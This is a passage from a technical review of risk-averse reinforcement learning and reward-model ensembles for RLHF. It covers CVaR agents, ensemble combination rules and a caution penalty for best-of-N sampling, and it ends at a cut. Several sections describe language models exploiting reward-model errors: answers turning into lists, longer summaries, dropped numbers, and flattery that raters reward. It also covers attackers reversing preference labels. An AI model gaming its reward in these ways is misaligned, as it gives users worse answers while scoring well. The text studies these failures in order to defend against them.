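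An agent can pool the two kinds of uncertainty without an environment model. *RACER* (2024) trains an ensemble of networks that each predict a distribution of returns, and maximises CVaR across them.

### Robots, currency and HIV treatment

Rigter and colleagues first tested 1R2R on twelve D4RL datasets for the simulated halfcheetah, hopper and walker robots. The simulators are deterministic, so the researchers judged agents by average score. On the medium data, 1R2R scored 74.5 on halfcheetah, 80.2 on hopper and 63.9 on walker, compared with 38.5, 29.6 and 45.5 for O-RAAC and 62.8, 63.9 and 84.0 for CODAC. RAMBO, an earlier algorithm by the same three researchers, scored higher than 1R2R on all three robots. It is risk-neutral toward randomness in the environment but trains its model to predict bad results for actions outside the data.

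Removing the probability shift isolates the effect of risk aversion. Without the shift, training on data from a random policy diverged for both the hopper and the walker. On the hopper's replay data, the score fell to 55.3, from 93.2 for the version of 1R2R that shifts probability gradually across all ten states. On the replay data for the other two robots, the agent did slightly better without risk aversion.

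A second ablation used a single model, so the agent could be averse only to the noise that model predicted. On the random data, training again diverged for the hopper and the walker. This suggests that aversion to disagreement between models had kept training stable there, as one would expect in deterministic simulators.

The other tests do involve chance. In one, an agent must exchange 100 units of currency before a deadline while the exchange rate moves at random. Waiting may bring a better rate or a much worse one. In another, the agent chooses doses of two HIV drugs whose effectiveness varies, and the reward accounts for both virus levels and side effects. The CVaR columns show the average over the worst 10% of episodes.

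| Method | Currency, CVaR | Currency, average | HIV, CVaR | HIV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with one model | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| O-RAAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

In the currency task, one model did nearly as well as five, so almost all the benefit came from aversion to chance. In the HIV task, RAMBO matched 1R2R without any aversion to chance, which suggests that pessimism about missing data was enough. The HIV ablations are harder to interpret because their scores varied widely between training runs. The experiments also didn't include an agent averse to disagreement between models but neutral about chance, so they isolate the effect of aversion to chance but not that of aversion to disagreement.

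Rigter and colleagues also added random gusts of wind to the hopper and walker. In strong wind, the hopper's CVaR on replay data was 51.4 with 1R2R and 30.5 without risk aversion. 1R2R did badly on some of the mixed medium and expert data. With the walker in strong wind, for example, its CVaR was 10.8, compared with 60.2 for TD3+BC, a risk-neutral method that stays close to recorded actions. Rigter and colleagues note that model-based methods tend to struggle with data that mix different kinds of behaviour.

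They describe risk aversion alone as enough to keep the policy near its data, but training on the recordings also helped. Half of each training batch was real data, and when they trained the windy walker on synthetic data only, its CVaR on the strong-wind replay data fell from 46.0 to 1.8. They also chose the risk level and the length of the simulated runs by testing agents in the real environment, which designers who have only recordings cannot do.

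### The recorded reward was correct

All these datasets contained the correct reward, so the experiments support the claim that a large spread can mark an estimate the agent shouldn't trust, but they are not evidence that 1R2R can correct a wrong reward. Its five models learn to predict rewards from the recordings. If the recorded rewards all leave out the same harm, all five models learn to leave it out too, so they don't disagree about it.

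A navigation experiment comes closer to testing a wrong reward. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot driving to a goal among eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it could only partly observe. The planner's basic objective counts distance to the goal but not collisions. Without a risk penalty, the robot collided in 26% of episodes. Wang then penalised disagreement between models of the environment, and collisions rose to 30% with a light penalty and 34% with a heavier one.

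The models disagreed where the robot's sensor readings were ambiguous or the data were sparse, and this disagreement correlated only weakly (0.11) with how close the robot was to a collision. Avoiding disagreement led the robot along predictable routes, some in narrow corridors near moving obstacles. Penalising small predicted distances to obstacles cut collisions to 1%, and a penalty from a small network trained on past collisions cut them to 14%. Both penalties give the planner information about collisions, so they amount to correcting the objective. Wang limits the finding to partly observed environments with abrupt dangers, and expects disagreement to be more useful where the agent can observe everything and the environment changes smoothly.

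### Models that agree and are wrong

Disagreement between the models can also fail to reveal their errors. If both models in the earlier example valued the unfamiliar action at 20, its CVaR would be 20 at every level, and the agent would choose an action actually worth 4. The agent would still choose it if the models valued it at 18 and 20, because its CVaR at 50% would be 18, far above the familiar action's 10.

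Recent measurements suggest that disagreement among an ensemble's models often ranks their errors well but understates the size of those errors. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined a published ensemble of five predictors for a four-legged robot. After 100 simulated steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. However, only 4.6% of errors were within one standard deviation, compared with the about 68% expected if the spread had matched the errors.

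One cause is that the five predictors share most of a network, so they can differ only in what they predict from the shared part's output. Another is that the released code feeds all five the same average prediction at each step, which stops their differences from accumulating. Letting each predictor continue from its own output raised the share to 33%. Both problems should affect 1R2R less, since it trains separate networks and simulates at most five steps. Singh did not train a policy, so the effect on behaviour is unknown.

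Disagreement between models may not even rank errors correctly far from the training data, where an offline agent most needs the ranking. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that disagreement ranked errors well only near that data. Adding models does not reliably fix this. When Rigter and colleagues used fifteen models instead of five on the windy walker, results were similar or slightly worse in most cases, and CVaR fell from 19.4 to 4.1 on the medium data with strong wind.

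An offline agent's estimates can also be wrong for reasons other than errors in its environment model. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaced the learned models with the true environment. Existing methods that penalise model uncertainty then failed completely on most environments, even though perfect models should have been the ideal case. Short simulated runs can end in states from which the agent never trains, so it never corrects their values. Perfect models leave no disagreement to penalise, so nothing stops the agent from pursuing those states if it overrates them.

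### Safe actions with noisy outcomes

The penalty can also be large where the estimates are correct. In the currency task, risk aversion lowered the average score by about a fifth, from 99.7 to 78.8. Someone who needs a minimum amount of money by the deadline might accept that loss. But a designer who cares about the average gains nothing from it if the swings do no harm beyond the lower returns already included in the score.

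Several later methods again separate knowledge uncertainty from chance. *RAMAC* (2025) combines CVaR with a separate constraint that keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour, as O-RAAC did. Yoo and Woo (2025), in *Model Risk-sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that small errors in estimated returns can cause large errors in estimated risk, and minimise the worst-case risk over a set of plausible alternatives. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises earlier methods for conflating the two kinds of uncertainty.

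*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate setting for each kind of uncertainty. Its method collects every probability distribution that explains the training examples near the current case almost as well as the best one does. The set is larger where similar examples are scarce. The method then chooses the prediction with the lowest worst-case tail loss over that set. One setting controls how plausible a distribution must be to enter the set, and the other controls how much of the tail counts.

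If the tail setting covers all outcomes, the method penalizes uncertainty about which model is correct but not randomness within each model. In the two-model example, it ranks each action by the lower of its averages under the two models. The familiar action scores 10, the unfamiliar one 4 and the noisy one 12, so the agent takes the noisy action, which really is the best of the three.

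## Disagreement among reward models for language models

When a language model answers a prompt, the outcome is the text it writes, so chance in the environment hardly matters and the important uncertainty is about the reward. An ensemble of reward models can measure this uncertainty if its members make different mistakes.

### How training finds the errors

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that the standard statistical model makes each preference depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

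$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$. A difference of 1 point means people prefer the answer with the higher reward 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 points means they prefer it 88% of the time.

The language model then trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

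where the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the language model as it was before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Because of the exponential, small errors in the reward can have large effects. Suppose the reward model overrates one kind of worthless answer by 5 points. With $\beta$ = 1, training makes these answers about 150 times as likely, relative to other answers, as an accurate reward would. With $\beta$ = 0.5, the factor is about 22,000. Answers that the reward model underrates merely become rare, so the errors that affect what the trained model writes are mostly overestimates.

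The reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers from other models or from an earlier version of the language model. As training moves the language model towards unfamiliar text, the reward model has to extrapolate, and the comparisons do little to prevent errors in its scores. The scores keep rising, while the true reward rises at first and then often falls, an effect researchers call overoptimisation.

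### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were the first to study ensembles as a remedy for overoptimisation in language models. They compared three ways to turn the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ that $k$ reward models give an answer into a single reward:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2.$$

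The mean is risk-neutral, so if one member greatly overrates an answer, the average rises and training can still exploit the error. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer. The last rule subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance, which lowers the reward of answers on which the members disagree.

Suppose that eight of ten reward models score a suspect answer 3 and the other two score it −1, while all ten score a plain answer 1.5. The mean for the suspect answer is 2.2, so the mean rule picks it. Its minimum is −1, so the minimum rule picks the plain answer. The variance is 2.56, and the third rule picks the plain answer if $\lambda$ is above about 0.27.

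Choosing the plain answer gains 2.5 points if the two low scores are right and loses 1.5 if the eight high scores are right. Caution therefore helps on average only if the low scores have more than a 37.5% chance of being right. Counting each model equally gives them a 20% chance. But training selects for answers with high scores, and so for answers that most of the ensemble overrates, which is a reason to give the low scores more than equal weight.

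The two cautious rules depend on the zero point of each member's scores, as the worst-case robot's choice did in Lavaland. Comparisons do not determine this zero point, because adding 5 points to a reward model's score for every answer to a prompt changes none of its predicted preferences. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore add a small training penalty that pushes the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026) takes a similar precaution and warns that practitioners often overlook it, so their standard deviations partly measure arbitrary offsets.

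### One formula for all three

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives these rules from a game against an adversary. The adversary chooses a probability $q_i$ for each reward model and tries to make the average score low, but pays for departing from equal probabilities. The effective reward of the answer is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

$$\tilde r = \min_q\left\{\sum_i q_i R_i + \beta \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{1/k}\right\}.$$

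The second sum is the KL divergence between the adversary's probabilities and equal ones. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities required to add up to one, gives

$$q_i = \frac{e^{-R_i/\beta}}{kC}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{k}\sum_j e^{-R_j/\beta}.$$

It follows that $\log(k q_i) = -R_i/\beta - \log C$. Substituting this into the second sum produces $-\sum_i q_i R_i - \beta\log C$. The scores cancel, leaving

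$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-R_i/\beta}\right).$$

This is the entropic risk of the ensemble's scores, with $1/\beta$ as the degree of risk aversion. The CVaR adversary can multiply a probability by up to $1/\alpha$ without penalty, whereas this adversary has no such limit but incurs a penalty for any change to the probabilities.

For the suspect answer at $\beta = 1$, the average of the exponentials is $0.8e^{-3} + 0.2e^{1}$, or about 0.583, and the effective reward is about 0.54. The adversary has raised the combined weight of the two low-scoring models from 20% to 93%. The plain answer's effective reward stays at 1.5, because all ten models give it the same score and reweighting them doesn't change the average.

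Like any entropic risk, the formula approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the minimum as $\beta$ approaches zero. If the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it equals exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

| Rule | Suspect answer, two models dissent | Suspect answer, all ten score it 3 | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
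| Mean | 2.2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Minimum | −1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.92 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Formula with $\beta$ = 1 | 0.54 | 3 | 1.5 |

If all ten models make the same error and score the suspect answer 3, every rule picks it, just as CVaR picked the overrated action when both environment models agreed.

The variance rule can also penalize an answer too much. When $\beta$ is below 0.4, it scores the suspect answer below −1, which is lower than any member's score and therefore lower than any weighted average of the ten. Small ensembles also give poor estimates of the variance. With five members and normally distributed scores, the typical error is about 71% of the variance. The paper still recommends the variance rule as a default, because a few members give even less information about the rest of the distribution.

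Developers must also choose $\beta$. The paper sets it equal to the coefficient on the penalty for leaving the reference policy, so there is one fewer setting to choose, but notes that the two numbers have different roles and need not be equal. In the example, the formula picks the plain answer only if $\beta$ is below about 2.4.

Uncertainty does not by itself imply pessimism. The paper also derives an optimistic formula, $\beta\log$ of the average of $e^{R_i/\beta}$, by treating policy choice as Bayesian inference. This formula gives the suspect answer a score of 2.78, which is above its mean. The reason to use the pessimistic formula is the expectation that training will exploit whatever the reward models overrate.

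### What ensembles gained in 2023

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment, so that they could compute the true reward. They labelled answers to 46,000 prompts with it and trained much smaller reward models on the labels. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble had five of these smaller models, which differed only in the order of their training data and the random starting values of their last layer.

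They first tested best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward, with $n$ up to 12,500. Compared with a single reward model, all three rules improved the final true reward by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the mean rule still led to overoptimisation, but the minimum and variance rules did not.

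In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it without a KL penalty. A small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which did noticeably lower performance. The rules differed because training on the mean led the language model towards answers on which the reward models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance among the reward models grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance rule.

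These gains came in a favourable setting. The large reward model both labelled the data and scored the results, so the labels had no systematic bias relative to the true reward. The small models' errors came from their limited size, limited data and random label noise. With human labels, if people habitually prefer longer answers, all ensemble members learn that preference from the same labels.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and built more varied ensembles. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each model five times on each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

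The 25 models were nearly equally accurate on ordinary held-out data. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models disagreed much more about answers that one of them had selected. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88. Other models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model gave that choice 2.63, and models with a different pretraining seed gave it 2.35. The score therefore fell less than half as much when the models shared the same pretraining.

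Pretraining forms a reward model's internal representation of text, and fine-tuning trains the model to turn that representation into a score. Models that start from the same representation tend to give similar scores to the same unfamiliar answer, even when their fine-tuning seeds differ. This applies to the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, whose members all shared a pretrained model.

The next table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected answer to one from the original language model. The system chose each answer from 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies, and the ensembles of five used the mean rule.

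| Task | Size of each reward model | One model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant replies | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
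| Assistant replies | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Varying the pretraining seed helped more in every row, but it takes a lot of compute. For summaries, five models with 770 million parameters each did about as well as one model with 3 billion.

The mean usually did at least as well as the cautious rules. With the largest models and different pretraining seeds, the win rate on summaries was 90.0% for the mean, 89.5% for the mean minus one standard deviation and 88.3% for the minimum. Most of the gain therefore came from averaging out random errors, which requires no risk aversion. Caution did slightly better only for smaller models on summaries. Coste and colleagues found a larger benefit from caution, perhaps because they selected from up to 12,500 answers and added label noise, which exposed the selection to more errors.

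In reinforcement learning, even ensembles with different pretraining seeds did not always prevent overoptimisation. With the smallest reward models on the summary task, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the judge's average score from −0.40 to −1.78 for a single reward model and from −0.37 to −0.82 for such an ensemble. The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. Scores from a separate language model without that training showed more overoptimisation.

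### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five exploits that survived even in ensembles with different pretraining seeds:

- Assistant replies turned into lists. About 8% of replies in the comparison data had this format, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training, about half did.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest passage copied word for word from the post also doubled.
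- News summaries that the researchers trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- Those news summaries also dropped numbers, which a summary can get wrong.

In the Reddit data, people slightly preferred longer summaries and copied text. Every reward model learned this preference and extended it to summaries far longer than any in the data. Short news summaries without figures contain fewer claims that could be false, so every reward model gave them high scores for accuracy.

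These are real examples of the case where all ten models score the suspect answer 3. The ensemble measured how much the result depended on random seeds, and the exploits did not depend on them. A larger ensemble with a harsher rule would miss the exploits too. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but often underestimate it far away, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They recommend measures that account for distance from the training data. Penalizing unfamiliar text when choosing among answers follows the same idea.

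Ensembles that need less compute may have even less variety. *RewardUQ* describes a common design in which several small scoring networks, or heads, share one pretrained language model. Each head receives only that model's numerical summary of an answer. If two answers have the same summary, each head must give them the same score, even if one is harmful. To keep the heads from converging, training penalises each one for moving far from its random starting values, but this cannot restore information that the shared summary has lost.

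### Adding disagreement among people

The method of Singha, published in April 2026, divides an action's average estimated value $\mu$ by a factor that grows with disagreement both within an ensemble and among the people who rate behaviour:

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(a\,\sigma_m + b\,\sigma_h)}.$$

Here $\sigma_m$ comes from five value estimates and $\sigma_h$ from three raters, with weights $a$ and $b$ respectively. At the paper's settings of $\lambda$ = 2 and $a$ = $b$ = 0.5, an action with an average value of 4 drops to 2 if the raters' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the value estimates agree.

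Singha tested the method in gridworlds and on simulated robots, not on language models. In the gridworlds, traps give a proxy reward of 4 per visit and a goal gives a reward of 10. In the smallest gridworld, an ordinary agent visited the trap about 16 times per episode. Discounting for model disagreement alone cut this to 4 visits, discounting for rater disagreement alone cut it to 9, and discounting for both cut it to about zero. An agent that measured both kinds of disagreement without discounting for them still made 13.5 visits.

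However, the raters were programs, and one of them had random errors with a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps but 0.2 elsewhere, so the experiment built the link between disagreement and harm into the data. A trap that all raters rated equally highly would have had little effect on $\sigma_h$, and $\sigma_m$ would have shrunk as the agent visited the trap and received consistent rewards.

It is also unclear how well the cautious agent did the task. Its average true return was −4.0, against −19.8 for the ordinary agent, but an agent that used all 40 steps without reaching the goal would also score −4.0. The cautious agent's proxy return of 9.1, however, is about what a direct trip to the goal would earn.

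Division causes another problem when values are negative. An action worth −6 with a discount factor of 2 scores −3 and beats an action that is certain to be worth −4. Singha proves that the score has the right properties for positive values, so designers would have to shift their rewards to make them positive before using it. Subtracting a penalty avoids this problem.

### When some of the labels are false

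Risk aversion can also magnify errors in the reward. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies an agent that maximises CVaR over episodes while learning its reward from comparisons, some of which an attacker has reversed. CVaR can multiply an error in the reward of the worst episodes by up to $1/\alpha$.

Their method, published in September 2026, limits the influence of comparisons in poorly explored directions. It describes each episode by a list of features and compares it with a fixed reference episode. If the existing data contain little information about that combination of features, a single false label could greatly change the estimated reward, so the method gives the comparison a lower weight. It fixes this weight before the label is known.

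Ni and Lai prove an upper bound on regret, the total shortfall in CVaR compared with the best policy. Apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms, the bound for a known environment is

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha},$$

where $K$ is the number of episodes, $C$ is the largest possible number of reversed labels, $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ measures how strongly preferences respond to rewards. Lowering $\alpha$ from 100% to 5% multiplies the ordinary learning term by about 4.5, but the term for false labels by 20.

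In a small simulated environment with nine possible strategies and $\alpha$ = 20%, the method's regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 across four kinds of attack, with up to 20 reversed labels in 6,000 episodes. Without the weights, its regret was about twice as high. A version that ignored corruption sometimes had lower regret than the weighted method, but with 80 reversed labels, its set of plausible rewards excluded the true reward at some point in every trial.

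Although the agent uses CVaR, it explores by being optimistic about the reward, like other online methods. It plans with the most favourable reward in its plausible set, which offers no protection against a harm that the comparisons never reveal.

The estimated uncertainty also depends on which features are used. Ni and Lai assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that they know an upper limit on the number of reversed labels. If no feature represents a harm, the estimated uncertainty can shrink to almost nothing while the reward stays wrong. If nearly every rater prefers flattering answers, thousands of consistent labels will make the method more certain that flattery is good.

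### Reward models that output a distribution

A single reward model can also represent a spread of opinion by predicting a distribution instead of one score. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) estimates 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and safety. A separate network weights the attributes based on the prompt. The reward for training the language model is the average of $-e^{-\lambda r}$ over the combined quantiles. For a given distribution, this gives the same ranking of answers as the unifying formula with $\beta = 1/\lambda$.

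Dorka's distribution, however, represents differences among people's ratings, not the reward model's uncertainty. If 80% of users would rate an answer 3 and 20% would rate it −1, the formula again gives 0.54 at $\beta$ = 1, although nobody has made an error and the true average rating is 2.2. Designers may want this penalty if they think a bad experience for one user in five should count for more than it does in the average. But the penalty also applies to harmless answers on which people's tastes differ.

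Dorka trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter language model, one on the expected reward and one on the risk-averse reward. The risk-averse version ended with higher estimates for the lower quantiles of reward, from 5% to 25%, and about the same expected reward. These estimates came from the reward model used in training, so they would also rise if the language model had learned to exploit it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would have found fewer of the answers bad.

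The measure can miss an unfamiliar answer if the model predicts a narrow, high distribution for it. It can also miss a conflict between attributes, because the method combines them one quantile at a time. For example, the combined 5% quantile is a weighted sum of the attributes' 5% quantiles. Suppose an answer is certainly very helpful, with a score of 1, and certainly unsafe, with a score of 0. With equal weights, every combined quantile is 0.5, so the distribution has no spread and risk aversion adds no penalty for the danger.

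*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* describes several successors. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) extends the standard preference model to output reward distributions, then penalises the language model for the uncertainty in those distributions. Other methods keep the scores from a single pretrained reward model but estimate a normal distribution over the weights of its last layer, which gives a variance for each answer with little extra computation. Both approaches estimate the distribution from the recorded comparisons, so a bias shared by all the comparisons can make it narrow and wrong.

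Better labels would make the size of the estimates more accurate. Standard training records only which answer won, so a comparison that people would decide 51% to 49% looks the same as one they would decide 99% to 1%. The paper recommends recording how confident the raters were and training with a measure that rewards accurate probabilities. That would help a reward model distinguish close calls from clear ones, but the model would still learn mistakes that confident raters share.

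*Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain* (2026) sends answers that the reward model is uncertain about to a more capable language model instead of lowering their reward. This judge may approve harmless answers that a penalty would have marked down. But an exploit that the reward model scores highly and confidently never reaches the judge.

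## Choosing the best of many answers with a penalty for unfamiliar text

Ensembles don't protect against an exploit that all their members overrate, and training several reward models takes a lot of compute. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) use a single reward model and lower the scores of unfamiliar answers, a method they call caution. It applies to best-of-$N$ sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of $N$ answers.

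### Why more answers can lower accuracy

Suppose that half of a language model's answers to some question are correct and 49.9% are wrong in ways that the reward model recognises. The other 0.1% are also wrong, but the reward model scores them above any correct answer. Best-of-$N$ then returns a correct answer if the sample contains at least one correct answer and no overrated one. The probability of this is

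$$0.999^N - 0.499^N,$$

which is 50% for a single answer, 99% for 8 answers, 60% for 512 and 2% for 4,096. A few extra samples help because one of them is probably correct. Thousands of samples hurt because one of them is probably overrated.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version of this. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the true reward falls short of a good comparison policy's by at most

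$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $C$ is large if the language model rarely writes the answers that the comparison policy favours, and $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the language model's ordinary answers. As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows. The second term arises because best-of-$N$ can make an answer up to $N$ times as likely, so errors that hardly affect the average over ordinary answers can dominate among the selected answers. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss grows at this rate.

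The same problem occurs in robot control. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot's policy propose up to 75 short action sequences at a time, and a checker with deliberately added errors chose among them. Across 60 tasks and three kinds of error, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised the share of episodes completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. An error-free checker raised it to 49.8%.

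Some tasks had large losses that the average does not show. In one task, passing a soda, completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. Discarding every action the checker predicted to be unsafe did not solve the problem. This filter relied on the same faulty predictions as the score, and with noise in the predicted object positions, the number of decisions that let an unsafe action through rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

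### The caution penalty

Caution reverses a technique called curiosity, which gives an agent extra reward for visiting states that a network predicts badly, so that it explores. Yu and colleagues use the prediction error as a penalty instead:

1. Pass an answer through the first ten layers of the reward model and record the resulting list of numbers, its features. The reward model itself stays fixed.
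2. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce these features for answers that the language model wrote to a set of training questions. This step doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.
3. For each new answer, measure the squared distance between the predictor's output $P(x,y)$ and the actual features $T(x,y)$.
4. Subtract a multiple of this distance from the reward model's score and return the answer with the highest result.

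The adjusted score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2.$$

Because the predictor has learned only from typical answers, it should make larger errors on atypical ones. Yu and colleagues rescale both the reward and the prediction error to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that, after rescaling, a long-winded answer has a reward of 2 and a prediction error of 1.5, while a plain answer has a reward of 0.5 and a prediction error of −0.5. At $\lambda = 1$, the plain answer scores 1.0 and the long-winded one scores 0.5. The plain answer scores higher whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.75.

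A more accurate predictor can make the system less accurate. Predictors with the same architecture as the reward model had about half the prediction error of simpler ones, but the system's accuracy was 78% to 80% with them and 81% to 82% with the simpler ones. According to Yu and colleagues, the better predictors also reproduce the features of unfamiliar answers, which weakens the signal that those answers are unfamiliar.

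### Results with 512 answers

In the experiments, a small language model with 3 billion parameters wrote the answers. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on the model's answers to questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. They then tested the system on other GSM8K questions, on the harder maths problems of MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy at $N = 512$, with the best accuracy at any $N$ from 1 to 512 in brackets.

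| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) | 80.3% (81.3%) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% (11.5%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% (17.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevents most of the fall in accuracy, but the reward model contributes little, since the penalty alone does almost as well. On the other two benchmarks, the penalty works better without the reward model. On BigBench-Hard, choosing the most familiar answer gives twice the accuracy of choosing the answer with the best combined score.

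Ignoring a bad reward model would only bring accuracy back to that of a randomly chosen answer. At $N = 1$ there is only one answer to choose, so the result is the accuracy of a random answer. That accuracy can be at most about 17.3%, the reward model's best result at any $N$. Selecting for familiarity therefore raised accuracy by roughly 5 points or more over a random choice. This is surprising because the predictor was trained only on maths answers, so a "familiar" answer to a BigBench-Hard question is one that resembles a worked solution to a school maths problem.

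The paper's examples suggest that much of this resemblance is in the format. The GSM8K prompt asked for the final number after four hash signs. For a problem about laundry, the reward model ranked a long answer first out of 1,000, although its number was wrong and it lacked the hash signs. The penalty moved it down to 996th. For another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues also note that most answers to the easier problems contain the correct number, and that the penalty filters out those that don't follow the format.

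If the grader accepts an answer only in the expected format, some of the gain in accuracy comes from better formatting rather than better reasoning. The 1.7% score on BigBench-Hard also suggests a formatting problem, because many of its questions offer only a few options and guessing would do better. Some long answers may also have hit the limit of 1,024 tokens before reaching a conclusion. Yu and colleagues explain the collapse differently. They say that on questions much harder than its training data, the reward model favours answers that merely look good. Both explanations could be true, and regrading the answers more leniently would help to distinguish between them.

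### Penalty strength and random features

Yu and colleagues varied the weight on unfamiliarity from 0, which uses only the reward, to 1, which uses only the penalty. They also tried replacing the reward model's features with those of a randomly initialised network, as curiosity research often does. These are the accuracies on GSM8K at $N = 512$:

| Weight on unfamiliarity | Reward model's features | Random features |
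|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 79.8% | 72.9% |

A light penalty hardly helps. If the weights form an ordinary weighted average, a penalty weight of 0.8 corresponds to $\lambda = 4$ in the formula, so unfamiliarity counts four times as much as the reward. The paper's appendix gives the default weight as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but the 81.1% in the main results fits only 0.8. The best weight also depends on the benchmark. On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, dropping the reward entirely would have worked better. Designers need some questions with known answers to find the best weight.

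Random features gave much smaller gains at every weight. The reward model's features describe aspects of an answer that matter for judging it, whereas random features can differ for reasons unrelated to quality. In a smaller test with 100 problems, features from deeper in the reward model also worked better, with 77% accuracy using the second layer and 84% using the tenth.

### What the theorem covers

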